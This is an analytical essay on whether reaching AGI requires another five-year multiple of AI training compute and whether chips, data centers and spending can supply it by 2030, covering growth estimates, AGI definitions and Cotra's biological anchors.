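# Does AGI Require Another Five Years of Compute Growth, and Can the Industry Deliver It by 2030?

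## The claim and the terms it depends on

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches skilled humans across most cognitive work. Forecasts of when developers will build it often start from computing power, or "compute": the arithmetic that chips carry out while a model learns and again while people use it. Developers have multiplied the compute behind their largest models by roughly four every year for more than a decade, and the models have become far more capable over the same period. Some forecasters run that growth forward and arrive at AGI near 2030. Their reasoning comes down to two premises and a conclusion:

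1. AGI needs a further increase in compute about as large as that of the past five years.
2. Chips, data centers, electricity and money will supply that increase by about 2030.
3. So the level of compute that AGI needs is reachable this decade.

No single author states the claim in exactly these words. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), an essay series written after he left OpenAI, Leopold Aschenbrenner measured the step between two of the company's language models, GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-4 (2023). He argued that another step of that size by the end of 2027 "very well could take us to AGI". Benjamin Todd also argues from another step of that size, but expects it to be complete around 2028, in *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, first published by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours in March 2025 and updated in October 2026.

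Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* (2024) uses the same measure to make a smaller claim, about supply. The research group concluded that by 2030 developers could probably train a model that exceeds GPT-4 in scale by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. It did not say that AGI needs such a model or would follow from one, and it left open whether companies would pay for it.

### What "needs" can mean

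Suppose, for illustration, that the past five years multiplied training compute by 1,000. "AGI needs another 1,000x" could then mean that the increase is necessary, so nobody will build AGI with less. On this reading, supplying 1,000x by 2030 would remove an obstacle but not guarantee AGI. The premises support a firm forecast only if supply falls short, in which case AGI will not arrive by 2030.

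It could also mean that the increase is sufficient, so that a competent developer who trains with that much compute will get AGI. Only this reading supports the inference that AGI will exist by 2030 if the compute does, and even then someone has to use the compute for the right kind of training run. A shortfall in supply would not rule out AGI by 2030, because AGI may need less compute than the sufficient amount.

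The claim could also be about what is typical. An increase in compute of roughly this size turned GPT-2, which struggled to stay coherent beyond a few sentences, into GPT-4, which passed school exams, and another might cover the remaining distance. This precedent supports an estimate of how likely that is, but doesn't prove it.

Aschenbrenner and Todd both mean something close to the "typical" reading. Aschenbrenner allows that an algorithmic breakthrough could bring AGI sooner, so the compute increase is not necessary, and that progress could stall for lack of training data, so it is not sufficient. Besides added compute, he counts on "unhobbling", his term for giving a model tools, memory and the ability to work through long problems. Todd, in 80,000 Hours, gives only about a 40% chance that AI with transformative effects will arrive in the next few years.

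One way to turn the typical reading into a forecast is to treat the compute level that AGI needs as an unknown and ask how likely it is to lie below what the industry can supply. Suppose a forecaster thinks this threshold is equally likely to fall in each of the six tenfold steps between today's level and a million times that. A supply of 1,000 times today's level covers three of the six steps, so this forecaster should put the chance that supply reaches the threshold at 50%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how two people who agree completely about the supply of compute can still disagree widely about AGI because they place the threshold differently.

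Whether the threshold exists is also disputed. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, separate two questions that the word "needs" combines: whether more compute will keep improving models, and whether the abilities it improves amount to general intelligence. They warn that the same level of input can produce systems with different abilities. Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?* (2025), commissioned by Google DeepMind, accepts premise 2 without drawing the conclusion about AGI. It forecasts that compute growth will continue to 2030 and lead to AI research assistants that eventually raise scientists' productivity by 10 to 20% on the tasks where they help.

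### Units of compute

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying 1.5 by 2.25. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip when Epoch AI wrote in 2024, performs about 1e15 (a 1 followed by 15 zeros) FLOP per second when it stores each number in 16 bits, and about twice that with 8 bits.

Training compute is the total number of FLOP that go into making one model:

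training compute = number of chips × speed per chip × utilization × running time

Utilization is the share of the chips' theoretical speed that a training run achieves. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 H100s for 72 days, or 6.2 million seconds. At full speed, those chips would have performed about 1e26 FLOP. Epoch AI gives the actual total as 4e25, which implies a utilization of about 40%.

Inference compute is the compute a finished model uses when it runs. If a model writes 10,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning instead of 100 before it answers, the inference compute for that answer rises about a hundredfold, while the training compute doesn't change. 80,000 Hours estimates roughly the same difference between GPT-4o and o1, the model OpenAI trained in 2024 to reason at length.

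Installed compute is the combined speed of all the AI chips in operation, worldwide or at one company. Analysts usually express it in H100-equivalents. A company with 60,000 H100s and 20,000 newer chips that are twice as fast has 100,000 H100-equivalents. If it reserves half that capacity for customers and trains a model on the rest for 100 days at 40% utilization, the training run uses about 1.7e26 FLOP.

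These quantities can grow at different speeds, which matters for premise 2. In a note to its article, 80,000 Hours estimates that spending on AI chips doubles each year and that the chips improve 1.6-fold, so total compute grows 3.2x a year. Training compute grew faster, at about 4x a year, because developers gave a rising share of their chips to training runs. That share cannot exceed 100%, so training compute cannot outgrow installed compute indefinitely unless runs keep getting longer or less wasteful. Inference capacity can also grow at a different rate from total compute. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a year in which the capacity for running AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks) grew 4.6-fold while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold.

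Algorithmic efficiency rises when better methods or data reduce the training compute needed to reach a given result. If a certain test score took 1e25 FLOP of training in 2023 and 1e24 two years later, efficiency rose tenfold, which is about the two-year rate that 80,000 Hours reports.

Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from newer methods since a base year. With 2023 as the base year, a training run that performs 1e25 FLOP in 2025 counts as 1e26 FLOP of effective compute, because 2023 methods would have needed 1e26 FLOP to get the same result.

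A requirement stated in effective compute can't be compared directly with a supply stated in physical compute, because effective compute also includes algorithmic gains. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so multiplying factors means adding their orders. Aschenbrenner forecasts about five orders of magnitude of effective compute growth between GPT-4 and the end of 2027, a factor of 100,000. He credits about two of the five to algorithms, which leaves about three, or 1,000x, for hardware. He considers 100x hardware growth very likely and 1,000x plausible.

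Epoch AI and Todd both compare their forecasts to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, but the forecasts differ tenfold in physical compute. Epoch AI's feasible training run for 2030 would use 2e29 FLOP, which is 10,000 times GPT-4's 2e25 before counting better algorithms. Todd's forecast involves about a 1,000x increase in physical compute, with better algorithms making up the rest of the jump.

### How yearly growth compounds

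If compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, it grows by a factor of *gⁿ* over *n* years. Over five years, growth of 4x a year multiplies compute by 4⁵ = 1,024, while growth of 2.5x a year multiplies it by about 98. The first yearly rate is only 1.6 times the second, but its five-year factor is more than ten times as large.

| Growth per year | Factor after five years | Orders of magnitude | Years to reach 1,000x |
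|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 1,024 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 3x | 243 | 2.4 | 6.3 |
| 2.5x | 98 | 2.0 | 7.5 |
| 1.5x | 7.6 | 0.9 | 17 |

Todd's headline number comes from this arithmetic. In the 80,000 Hours article, he multiplies 4x a year from physical compute by 3x a year from algorithms to get 12x a year in effective compute, or about 249,000x over five years. He rounds this to 300,000x over GPT-4 by around 2028. He is less consistent about physical compute. In a note, he puts the 2028 model at about 1,000 times GPT-4's training compute, but in a later passage he describes companies building clusters for 100 times. These figures match the table's five-year totals for growth of 4x and 2.5x a year, respectively.

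The starting date matters nearly as much as the rate. Aschenbrenner and Todd count from GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, so a good part of their repeat should already have happened. A claim made in October 2026 that AGI needs *another* five years of growth is different, because those five years end in October 2031. At 4x a year, compute would grow by a factor of about 360 between October 2026 and the end of 2030. Reaching the full 1,024x in that time would require growth to speed up to about 5.1x a year.

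### Which AGI

A compute requirement also depends on what counts as AGI. The table sets three definitions side by side.

| Definition | What the system must do | What decides the compute level |
|---|---|---|
| Automated AI research | All the work of an AI researcher or engineer | One occupation, with much code that a computer can check |
| Most valuable work | Most economically valuable work, at or above human level | Jobs of middling difficulty for AI |
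| Every non-physical occupation | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional in each one | The single occupation that AI finds hardest |

The AI-research definition is Aschenbrenner's, and the one about economically valuable work is Sarma and colleagues' main definition. The most demanding definition comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records.

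Suppose a training run of 1e27 FLOP were enough to automate AI research, 1e28 were enough to automate most valuable work, and 1e30 were enough to automate every non-physical occupation. Nobody knows the real figures, or whether a single figure exists for any of the three. If the industry can manage 2e29 by 2030, AGI is within reach this decade under the first two definitions but not under the Forecasting Research Institute's, which is the third. The three forecasters could therefore agree on all the facts and still give different answers because they define AGI differently.

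Current training methods give some reason to expect the requirements to differ in roughly this order. Developers now improve models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works best where a computer can check the answer quickly, as with code and mathematics. The strongest objection that 80,000 Hours raises against its own forecast is that AI may become superhuman at such work but stay poor at long, ill-defined projects that depend on a lot of context. A definition that covers every non-physical occupation includes many such projects. AI research involves some too, since researchers must choose which experiment deserves a month of computing time, and a computer can't quickly check that choice.

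The size of the gap between these definitions' requirements is disputed. If AI systems took over AI research, they might find better algorithms so quickly that meeting the strictest definition would take hardly any more hardware than meeting the narrow one. Todd thinks such a feedback loop could compress three to five years of progress into less than one. If the loop is weak, getting from AI that automates AI research to AI that beats a top professional at everything will take more chips, data or time.

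Authors also change definitions partway through. Aschenbrenner defines AGI as a system that can do the job of an AI researcher, but writes on the same page that these systems could automate practically all cognitive jobs, which is a much larger claim. 80,000 Hours starts with a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans, but later, in an argument from revenue growth, uses the lower bar of a system that can do most remote work. Evidence that a level of compute is enough for the easier target does not show that it is enough for the harder one.

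Survey answers show how much wording can matter. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for full automation of labor was 69 years later than the median date for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that match or beat humans at their work. Part of that gap is about adoption, because full automation requires firms to use the systems, which can happen long after the systems are capable enough. A forecast based on training compute can at best estimate when a capable system will first exist, probably inside the company that built it.

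## How much AI compute grew in the past five years

The size of "another five years of growth" depends on the measure of compute. The past increase was very different for the largest training run, the largest single data center, the chips one company uses, and all the AI chips in the world.

| Measure | Years covered | Growth per year | Five-year factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest known training run, GPT-3 to Grok 4 | 2020–2025 | 4.4x | 1,600 |
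| Trend fitted to the largest language-model runs | 2020 onward | 5x | 3,125 |
| Leading AI supercomputers | 2019–2025 | 2.5x | 100 |
| Largest single data center | 2024–2026 | 3.3x | 380 (extrapolated) |
| OpenAI's total compute | 2023–2025 | 4.1x | 1,200 (extrapolated) |
| Worldwide stock of AI chips | 2022 onward | 3.3x | 390 (extrapolated) |

The data for the last three rows cover less than five years, so their five-year factors are extrapolated from the growth rate over that shorter period. Forecasters usually quote the figure for training runs, whose compute grew fastest.

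### From GPT-3 to Grok 4

OpenAI released GPT-3, the largest model of its day, in late May 2020. Training a language model of this kind takes about six FLOP per parameter (an adjustable number in the network) for each token of text. OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3.15e23 FLOP (6 × 175 billion × 300 billion). Epoch AI gives the total as 3e23 FLOP.

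xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that training it took about 5e26 FLOP, and in September 2026 still listed it as the largest known training run. That is roughly 1,600 times the compute used to train GPT-3, or growth of 4.4x a year over the five years between the two models.

The Grok 4 figure is much less certain than the GPT-3 one. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 246 million H100-hours, based on what was known about Grok 3 and an assumption about how far xAI had scaled up. It warns that xAI's public statements are often vague. At the H100's full 16-bit speed, 246 million hours would yield about 8.9e26 FLOP, so a total of 5e26 implies 56% utilization. Meta achieved about 40% with Llama 3.1 405B. If xAI also achieved 40%, Grok 4 took about 3.5e26 FLOP and the five-year growth factor drops to about 1,100. If xAI did part of the work in faster 8-bit arithmetic, the 5e26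 figure could instead be too low.

Epoch AI's fitted trend implies a larger increase than the 1,600x between GPT-3 and Grok 4. Epoch estimates that training compute for the largest language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, which compounds to 3,125x over five years. The 90% confidence interval is 4x to 6x a year, or 1,024x to 7,776x over five years, so the 1,600x increase is compatible with the trend.

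The two numbers differ mainly because one compares two models and the other fits a line through many. GPT-3 is a high starting point because language models had only just caught up with the largest AI systems of other kinds when it appeared. A line through the top five models of the time can start lower and climb more steeply. The choice of end point also affects the rate. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, released in February 2025, was trained with 4.6e26 FLOP. Ending the comparison there gives almost the same increase over a period five months shorter, or 4.7x a year.

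In 2024, Epoch AI compared the growth in training compute since GPT-3 with rates of 4x and 5x a year. At 4x, the largest model would have used 1e25 FLOP by GPT-4's release in March 2023, and at 5x it would have used 3e25. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 used 2e25. Google's Gemini Ultra, at 5e25 in December 2023, also fell between the two projections for that date.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated in November 2026, puts growth in the top-five trend since 2020 at about 10,000x. At 5x a year, that much growth takes about 5.7 years, and the extra eight months more than triple the five-year figure. Treating 10,000x as five years of growth therefore greatly overstates how much compute must grow to repeat the past five years.

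### How solid the estimates are

Most developers of leading models don't publish enough information to determine how much compute training took. Epoch AI calculates the total directly when it has enough detail. For GPT-4, it used the training hardware, an assumption about its utilization, and the length of the run. For Llama 3.1 405B, it used the model's size and the amount of training data, as in the GPT-3 calculation above.

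When it has neither kind of detail, the group infers compute from test scores. It plots the scores of models with known training compute, fits a curve, and uses it to estimate the compute that matches the closed model's score. The group tested this method by hiding known compute values and predicting them. The predictions were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and the estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6e24 FLOP, against a true figure of 1.0e24. The group doesn't use the method for reasoning models such as o1, whose scores also depend on how long they reason before answering.

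A 2.2x error in Grok 4's compute total would be large for a single model, but it would only change yearly growth over the five years since GPT-3 from 4.4x to 3.7x or 5.1x.

The choice of models can matter more. In its 2024 analysis, Epoch AI found that compute for the ten largest AI models of any kind had grown 4.2x a year since 2018. When it added AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing systems that used huge amounts of compute on simulated games, the rate fell to 3.3x. For large language models after mid-2020, it found a rate of 5x, with an interval of 3.1x to 7.3x. Over five years, 3.3x a year compounds to 390x, about an eighth of the total at 5x a year.

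### More chips, longer runs, faster chips

Epoch AI has also broken down the growth in training compute since 2018. The ranges span the 10th to 90th percentiles, and the last column shows each central rate compounded over five years.

| Source of growth | Growth per year | Range | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x–1.91x | 14x |
| Length of the run | 1.53x | 1.37x–1.71x | 8.4x |
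| Speed per chip | 1.41x | 1.36x–1.48x | 5.6x |

Multiplying these rates gives about 3.6x a year, less than the 4.2x the group found by measuring training compute directly. The figures differ because at least one of the three quantities is unknown for many models. Among models with data on all three, the product grew 4.3x a year. Utilization may have contributed another 1.1x a year, but the researchers had figures for only 22 models and left it out.

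Developers can keep adding more and faster chips for as long as factories, electricity and budgets allow. The length of a training run has a separate limit, because a run that goes on too long produces a worse model than a shorter one that starts later.

Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. An earlier start buys more training time but commits the developer to older chips and methods. Epoch AI assumes that chips improve 1.35x a year per dollar and that algorithms improve 3x, which makes about 4.05x together. A run of *L* years, timed to end on the chosen date, then delivers useful compute in proportion to

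*L* / 4.05^*L*

This peaks at *L* = 1/ln 4.05, or about 0.71 years (8.6 months). Epoch's central estimate of the longest sensible run is also 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

The length of training runs for large language models has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020. Over the five years in the table, it grew more than eightfold. At 1.4x a year, it would reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029. By May 2027, it would have grown a further 1.8x from Grok 4's release.

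If training runs stop getting longer, more chips and faster chips, at their past rates of growth, would multiply training compute by about 77 over five years. Starting from the directly measured growth of 4.2x a year and dividing out the growth in run length gives about 150x. Both figures are less than a tenth of the 1,600x needed for a repeat. Epoch points out that developers could compensate by adding chips faster, either by building clusters more quickly or by spreading a run over several of them. To make up for the lost growth in run length, the number of chips per run would have to grow about 2.6x a year instead of 1.7x.

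Utilization has a ceiling as well. A developer that now achieves 40% could gain 2.5x at the very most, and only once.

### Sites, companies and the world

The capacity of the largest sites grew more slowly than the compute used in training runs. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months, which is 2.5x a year, or about 100x in five years.

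Growth has been faster recently. Epoch AI tracks the record for computing capacity at a single data center. In August 2024, Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, held the record with about 80,000 H100-equivalents. By late May 2026, Meta's Prometheus held it with about 760,000. The record doubled every seven months over this period, or grew 3.3x a year. In November 2026, Epoch AI put the largest known site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, at 1.5 million, and companies have announced bigger ones. But the series covers little more than two years, and it jumps when companies switch on new buildings.

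A training run can span more than one site. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several clusters because no single one of its clusters could supply enough compute, according to its chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of technical notes.

OpenAI's compute growth is the best documented of any single company's because it disclosed the power capacity of its data centers, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts these figures to 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents. Power roughly tripled each year, but computing capacity rose about 17-fold over the two years, or 4.1x a year, because newer chips do more computation per watt. The estimates cover all the chips OpenAI uses, nearly all of which it rents.

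The conversion requires assumptions about which Nvidia chips OpenAI's suppliers installed and when. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million for the end of 2025. It also gives a second estimate based on cloud spending, which agrees closely for the end of 2025, at 1.64 million, but is 506,000 for the end of 2024. OpenAI's compute grew 3.2x in 2025 by the spending method and 4.5x by the power method. These estimates are uncertain and cover only two years, so they can't establish a five-year trend.

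OpenAI also uses much of this capacity to serve users. About half went to research and training in 2025, a smaller share than in 2024, so the compute available for developing models grew less than the total.

Estimates of worldwide AI compute growth are based on chip sales. Emberson fitted a trend to the compute sold each quarter and found growth of 3.3x a year since 2022 (*Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*). A summary of the same research, *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), gives a 90% interval of 2.7x to 4.1x a year. Over five years, growth at the low and high ends of that interval would compound to about 140x and 1,160x.

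Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Fewer were operating by then, about 16 million if a chip takes three months to go into service and about 12 million if it takes six.

### Stock and yearly additions

The stock of AI compute is all the compute accumulated so far, and additions are what the industry sells in a quarter or a year. They can grow at different rates, and forecasters sometimes quote one as if it were the other. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that quarterly additions had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023, when Nvidia's H100 sales surged after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

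When growth in additions slows, growth in the total stock of AI compute slows later. According to Epoch AI, the world's stock tripled in 2025, from about 6.7 million to 20 million H100-equivalents, an addition of 13.3 million. If additions grew 2.5x a year from there and no chips retired, the industry would add 33 million in 2026 and the stock would grow 2.7x. In 2027 the industry would add 83 million and the stock would grow 2.6x. After a few more years, the stock would also grow about 2.5x a year. Unless additions speed up again, then, the stock will grow more slowly than the 3.3x a year measured since 2022.

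Epoch AI saw signs that growth in compute additions had slowed further within the period since 2024, but the evidence was not statistically significant. The apparent slowdown could also reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had recorded no sales of its Rubin chips by the end of July 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of Google's own AI chips shipped through its supplier Broadcom doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

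Longer runs explain much of the difference between these series and the 1,600x increase in the largest training run. Run length grew 1.4x to 1.5x a year, which accounts for a factor of five to eight, so the computing speed used for the largest run rose only 200x to 300x. That is much closer to the growth in single sites and in the worldwide stock of compute. Training across several sites and better utilization could explain part of the remaining gap, but the series cover different years, so an exact breakdown isn't possible.

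Leading companies have also increased their share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20% of operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and quadrupled their combined compute each year while the world's stock tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% in five. With little share left to gain, they could then expand only about as fast as the world's supply.

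### GPT-4.5, GPT-5 and the gap in 2026

Training compute did not rise with every new model. Until 2025, each whole-number generation of GPT used about 100 times the training compute of the one before. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a GPT-5 that kept to this pattern would have needed about 1e27 FLOP for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. But GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier.

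Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in post-training, the training done after pre-training, including reinforcement learning. Developers used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, new methods for training reasoning models made extra post-training so much more useful that developers could match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In the article's illustration, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training now achieve the performance that used to require $200 million and $2 million. The tenfold reduction is a rough estimate that varies with the test.

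OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, but that would have needed more experiments on a larger, slower model, and more tasks and data for reinforcement learning, at a time when Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Josh You, a data analyst at the research group, told Transformer he believes OpenAI saw GPT-4.5's coding as a disaster because a smaller Anthropic model did better. OpenAI therefore pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

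It is unclear how far compute fell, partly because GPT-4.5's total is so uncertain. An older list from Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5 at 6.4e25 FLOP, but at Grok 4's estimated cost per FLOP, the $200 million in the illustration would buy about 2e26 FLOP, three times as much.

GPT-5 was not an isolated case. Epoch AI notes that in the two and a half years after GPT-4, the largest training runs grew about 5x a year, while most state-of-the-art models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. That is growth of less than 1.6x a year. The largest runs often did not produce the best models, so a five-year growth factor based on them probably overstates how much the best models' final training runs grew.

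Denain and Wu explain that before the final training run, a developer also uses compute to run many experiments, generate training data and train models it never releases. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute for research and training rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total than developing GPT-4.5, even though its final run was smaller. Anyone who claims that AGI needs another 1,600-fold increase in compute therefore has to specify whether they mean one run or the whole research effort.

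The article expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because post-training compute was growing too fast to stay a small share of the total for long. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but there is no public compute figure to check this prediction against. Neither Epoch nor any developer appears to have published an estimate for any closed frontier model of 2026. There is therefore little evidence that the 5x trend holds for the most recent models.

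Vladimir Nesov, an outside commentator, guesses that the largest models of 2026 took about 1.3e27 FLOP to train, and thinks Anthropic's Mythos 5 is probably one of them. His estimate is based on assumptions about hardware and model design, not on company disclosures. If he is right, the training compute of the largest models grew about 4x a year over the six years after GPT-3, but only 2.6x in the year after Grok 4.

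The compute needed for another 1,600x increase depends on the starting point. Starting from Grok 4, it would mean a training run of 8e29 FLOP, four times the 2e29 that Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030 in its 2024 supply study. Starting from Nesov's figure, it would mean about 2e30 FLOP, ten times Epoch AI's figure.

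## How much more compute AGI might need

If training compute grew from Grok 4's level by the same factor as over the past five years, the resulting training run would use 8e29 FLOP. Forecasters have estimated how much compute AGI would need by comparing AI training with the human brain, extrapolating how well models predict text, counting past jumps in ability or abilities still missing, and starting from what current systems can do. Their estimates range from almost no increase to trillions of times the compute of today's largest training run.

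### Brain-based anchors

In 2020, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report called *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. She asked when a developer could afford to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning a model whose copies would together change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In an interview on AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she explained that this definition deliberately specifies only the AI's impact. A system that matched skilled humans at most cognitive work would probably qualify.

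Cotra treats the brain as proof that some finite amount of computation produces general intelligence, so estimating the computation that "trained" the brain should give some indication of how much a machine needs. But that computation could cover one person's childhood or the whole of evolution, so she used six anchors and gave each a weight. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* lists the anchors with their median compute requirements, all of which assume the training methods of 2020.

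| Anchor | What it takes as the model for training | Weight | Median FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | One brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 5% | 1e28 |
| Short horizon | Brain-like network, feedback after 1 second to 17 minutes | 15% | 1e32 |
| Genome | Brain-speed network with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 10% | 1e33 |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like network, feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% | 3e34 |
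| Long horizon | Brain-like network, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 20% | 1e37 |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% | 1e41 |

Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that every anchor is too low. The medians span 13 orders of magnitude.

Cotra counted operations directly for the lifetime and evolution anchors. For evolution, she assumed that about 1e21 ancestors were alive at any time, each computing roughly as much as a nematode worm. She raised the lifetime figure above the raw count, partly because human technology tends to be less efficient than its natural counterparts. The raw count also implied that a system with as much compute as AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program, had a substantial chance of being transformative, but AlphaStar was not.

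The other four anchors start from the brain's speed and multiply three quantities:

training compute = FLOP per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much material as a person handles in one second. For a language model, that is three or four words. The number of data points grows with the size of the network. The middle term, which Cotra called the effective horizon length, is how much the model must process before training can measure whether a change to it helped. For predicting the next word, that takes about a second. If a model could only learn to run a company by running one for a year and seeing whether it made money, each data point would take 30 million seconds. Cotra named horizon length as her largest source of uncertainty, and it can vary by a factor of a billion.

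The analogy to biology is the weakest step. Nobody has shown that a machine needs what the brain needed, and each anchor depends on a different guess about which part of biology matters. Some readers treated the evolution anchor as a safe upper limit because evolution was an extremely wasteful search. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* disputes this. The 1e41 FLOP covers computation inside animals, but anyone repeating evolution on a computer would also have to simulate the world the animals lived in, which would take far more computing resources than storing text or running an Atari game.

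Critics also objected to averaging such different guesses. David Roodman, an economist who reviewed the draft in April 2020, mainly criticized its "ecumenical" approach, according to *Roodman's Thoughts on Biological Anchors*. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* explains that averaging several estimates cancels out noise if the method behind them is sound, but can't fix a method unconnected to what it is meant to estimate. The essay takes the use of nematodes as a sign of such a method, since how much individual worms computed has no obvious bearing on how humans evolved.

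Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, agreed with many of the specific criticisms but still found the anchors useful. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argues that they limit the range of plausible dates but don't identify a specific one. That defense is reasonable, but it means the anchors can't be used to show that AGI needs any particular increase in compute.

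### The anchors after six years

Because the anchors assume 2020 methods, comparing them directly with Grok 4's 5e26 FLOP overstates how much more compute AGI would need. If algorithmic efficiency has risen 3x a year since 2020, a rate the next section examines, it has improved by a factor of 243 in five years. A developer using 2020 methods would then have needed about 1.2e29 FLOP to match Grok 4, which is 12 times the lifetime anchor. Since Grok 4 did not transform the world, either that anchor is too low or the algorithmic gains are smaller than assumed.

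The midpoint of Cotra's weights falls on the medium-horizon anchor, which is about 250,000 times Grok 4's effective compute. If physical compute keeps growing 4x a year and algorithms keep improving 3x a year, effective compute would grow by that much in another five years. Physical compute alone would grow about 1,000x over the same period.

But this match depends heavily on how fast algorithms are assumed to improve. Cotra herself assumed that better algorithms would halve the required compute only every two to three years. At that rate, reaching the same anchor would take almost a million times Grok 4's physical compute.

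Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was also her least accurate input, according to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He says she assumed an improvement of about 30% a year, while the measured rate was 200%. Over five years, those rates compound to 3.7x and 243x. Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other. Her forecasts for spending and hardware prices held up much better, though she left out growth in the length of training runs.

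The same compute requirements can also give very different dates. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* kept Cotra's requirements but replaced some of her other inputs with forecasts from people with strong track records. This moved the median date for transformative AI from 2050 to around 2090.

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra revised the view in her draft, and most of the changes lowered the compute requirement. She changed the target from a model that could do almost everything a remote worker does to one that could automate most of machine-learning research, because such a model could then help develop the rest. She also became less convinced that the first transformative models would have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. The need to train models for that kind of learning had been her main reason for expecting long horizons.

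Cotra added a "GPT-N" anchor, a language model scaled up to roughly the size of a brain. It gets feedback after about one subjective second, compared with an average of about 32 seconds for her short-horizon anchor. With everything else unchanged, GPT-N would need about 3e30 FLOP with 2020 methods, or about 26 times Grok 4's effective compute. Cotra raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% in 2020 to 35%, and put the probability by 2030 at 15%.

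One of Cotra's smaller changes went the other way, raising her estimate of the compute AGI needs. In 2022, DeepMind's results from training a model called Chinchilla showed that developers had been training models that were too large on too little data. Correcting this let them reach the same performance with less compute. But Cotra had set the size of her network by reference to the brain, so the finding meant that it needed more data and therefore more compute. A commenter on her post objected that a more efficient way to train models can't be a reason to expect AGI later. This seems to be a valid objection to her method unless the human brain is itself close to the best size for the data it gets.

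Alexander thinks later evidence has ruled out the anchor with a horizon of seconds, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and have moved on to tasks that take hours, without becoming AGI. But he confuses Cotra's horizon, which is the delay before feedback during training, with the length of task that a finished model can complete. Developers trained today's models largely on next-word prediction, with feedback after about a second, yet the models can complete tasks that take people hours. That makes short-horizon training look more promising than it did in 2020. Also, no one has yet trained a model with the 1e32 FLOP of effective compute that the short-horizon anchor requires.

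### Matching human text over long passages

In 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI proposed estimating how much compute a model needs before a reader can't tell its writing from a person's over a long passage. This method, called the direct approach, doesn't rely on comparisons with the brain. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* combines this estimate with assumptions about investment, hardware prices and algorithmic progress to give a probability of transformative AI for each year.

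The calculation needs a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's error from its size and training data. The Chinchilla researchers fitted this one:

*L* = 1.69 + 406.4/*N*^0.34 + 410.7/*D*^0.28

*L* is the model's average error when it predicts the next token, *N* is its number of parameters, and *D* is the number of tokens in its training data. The constant 1.69 represents the unpredictability of human text, which no model can remove. The other two terms are the excess error, which shrinks as the model and its data grow. Since training takes about 6*ND* FLOP, the formula gives the best split between model size and data for any compute budget. At that split, excess error is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.154, so tenfold more compute removes about 30% of it.

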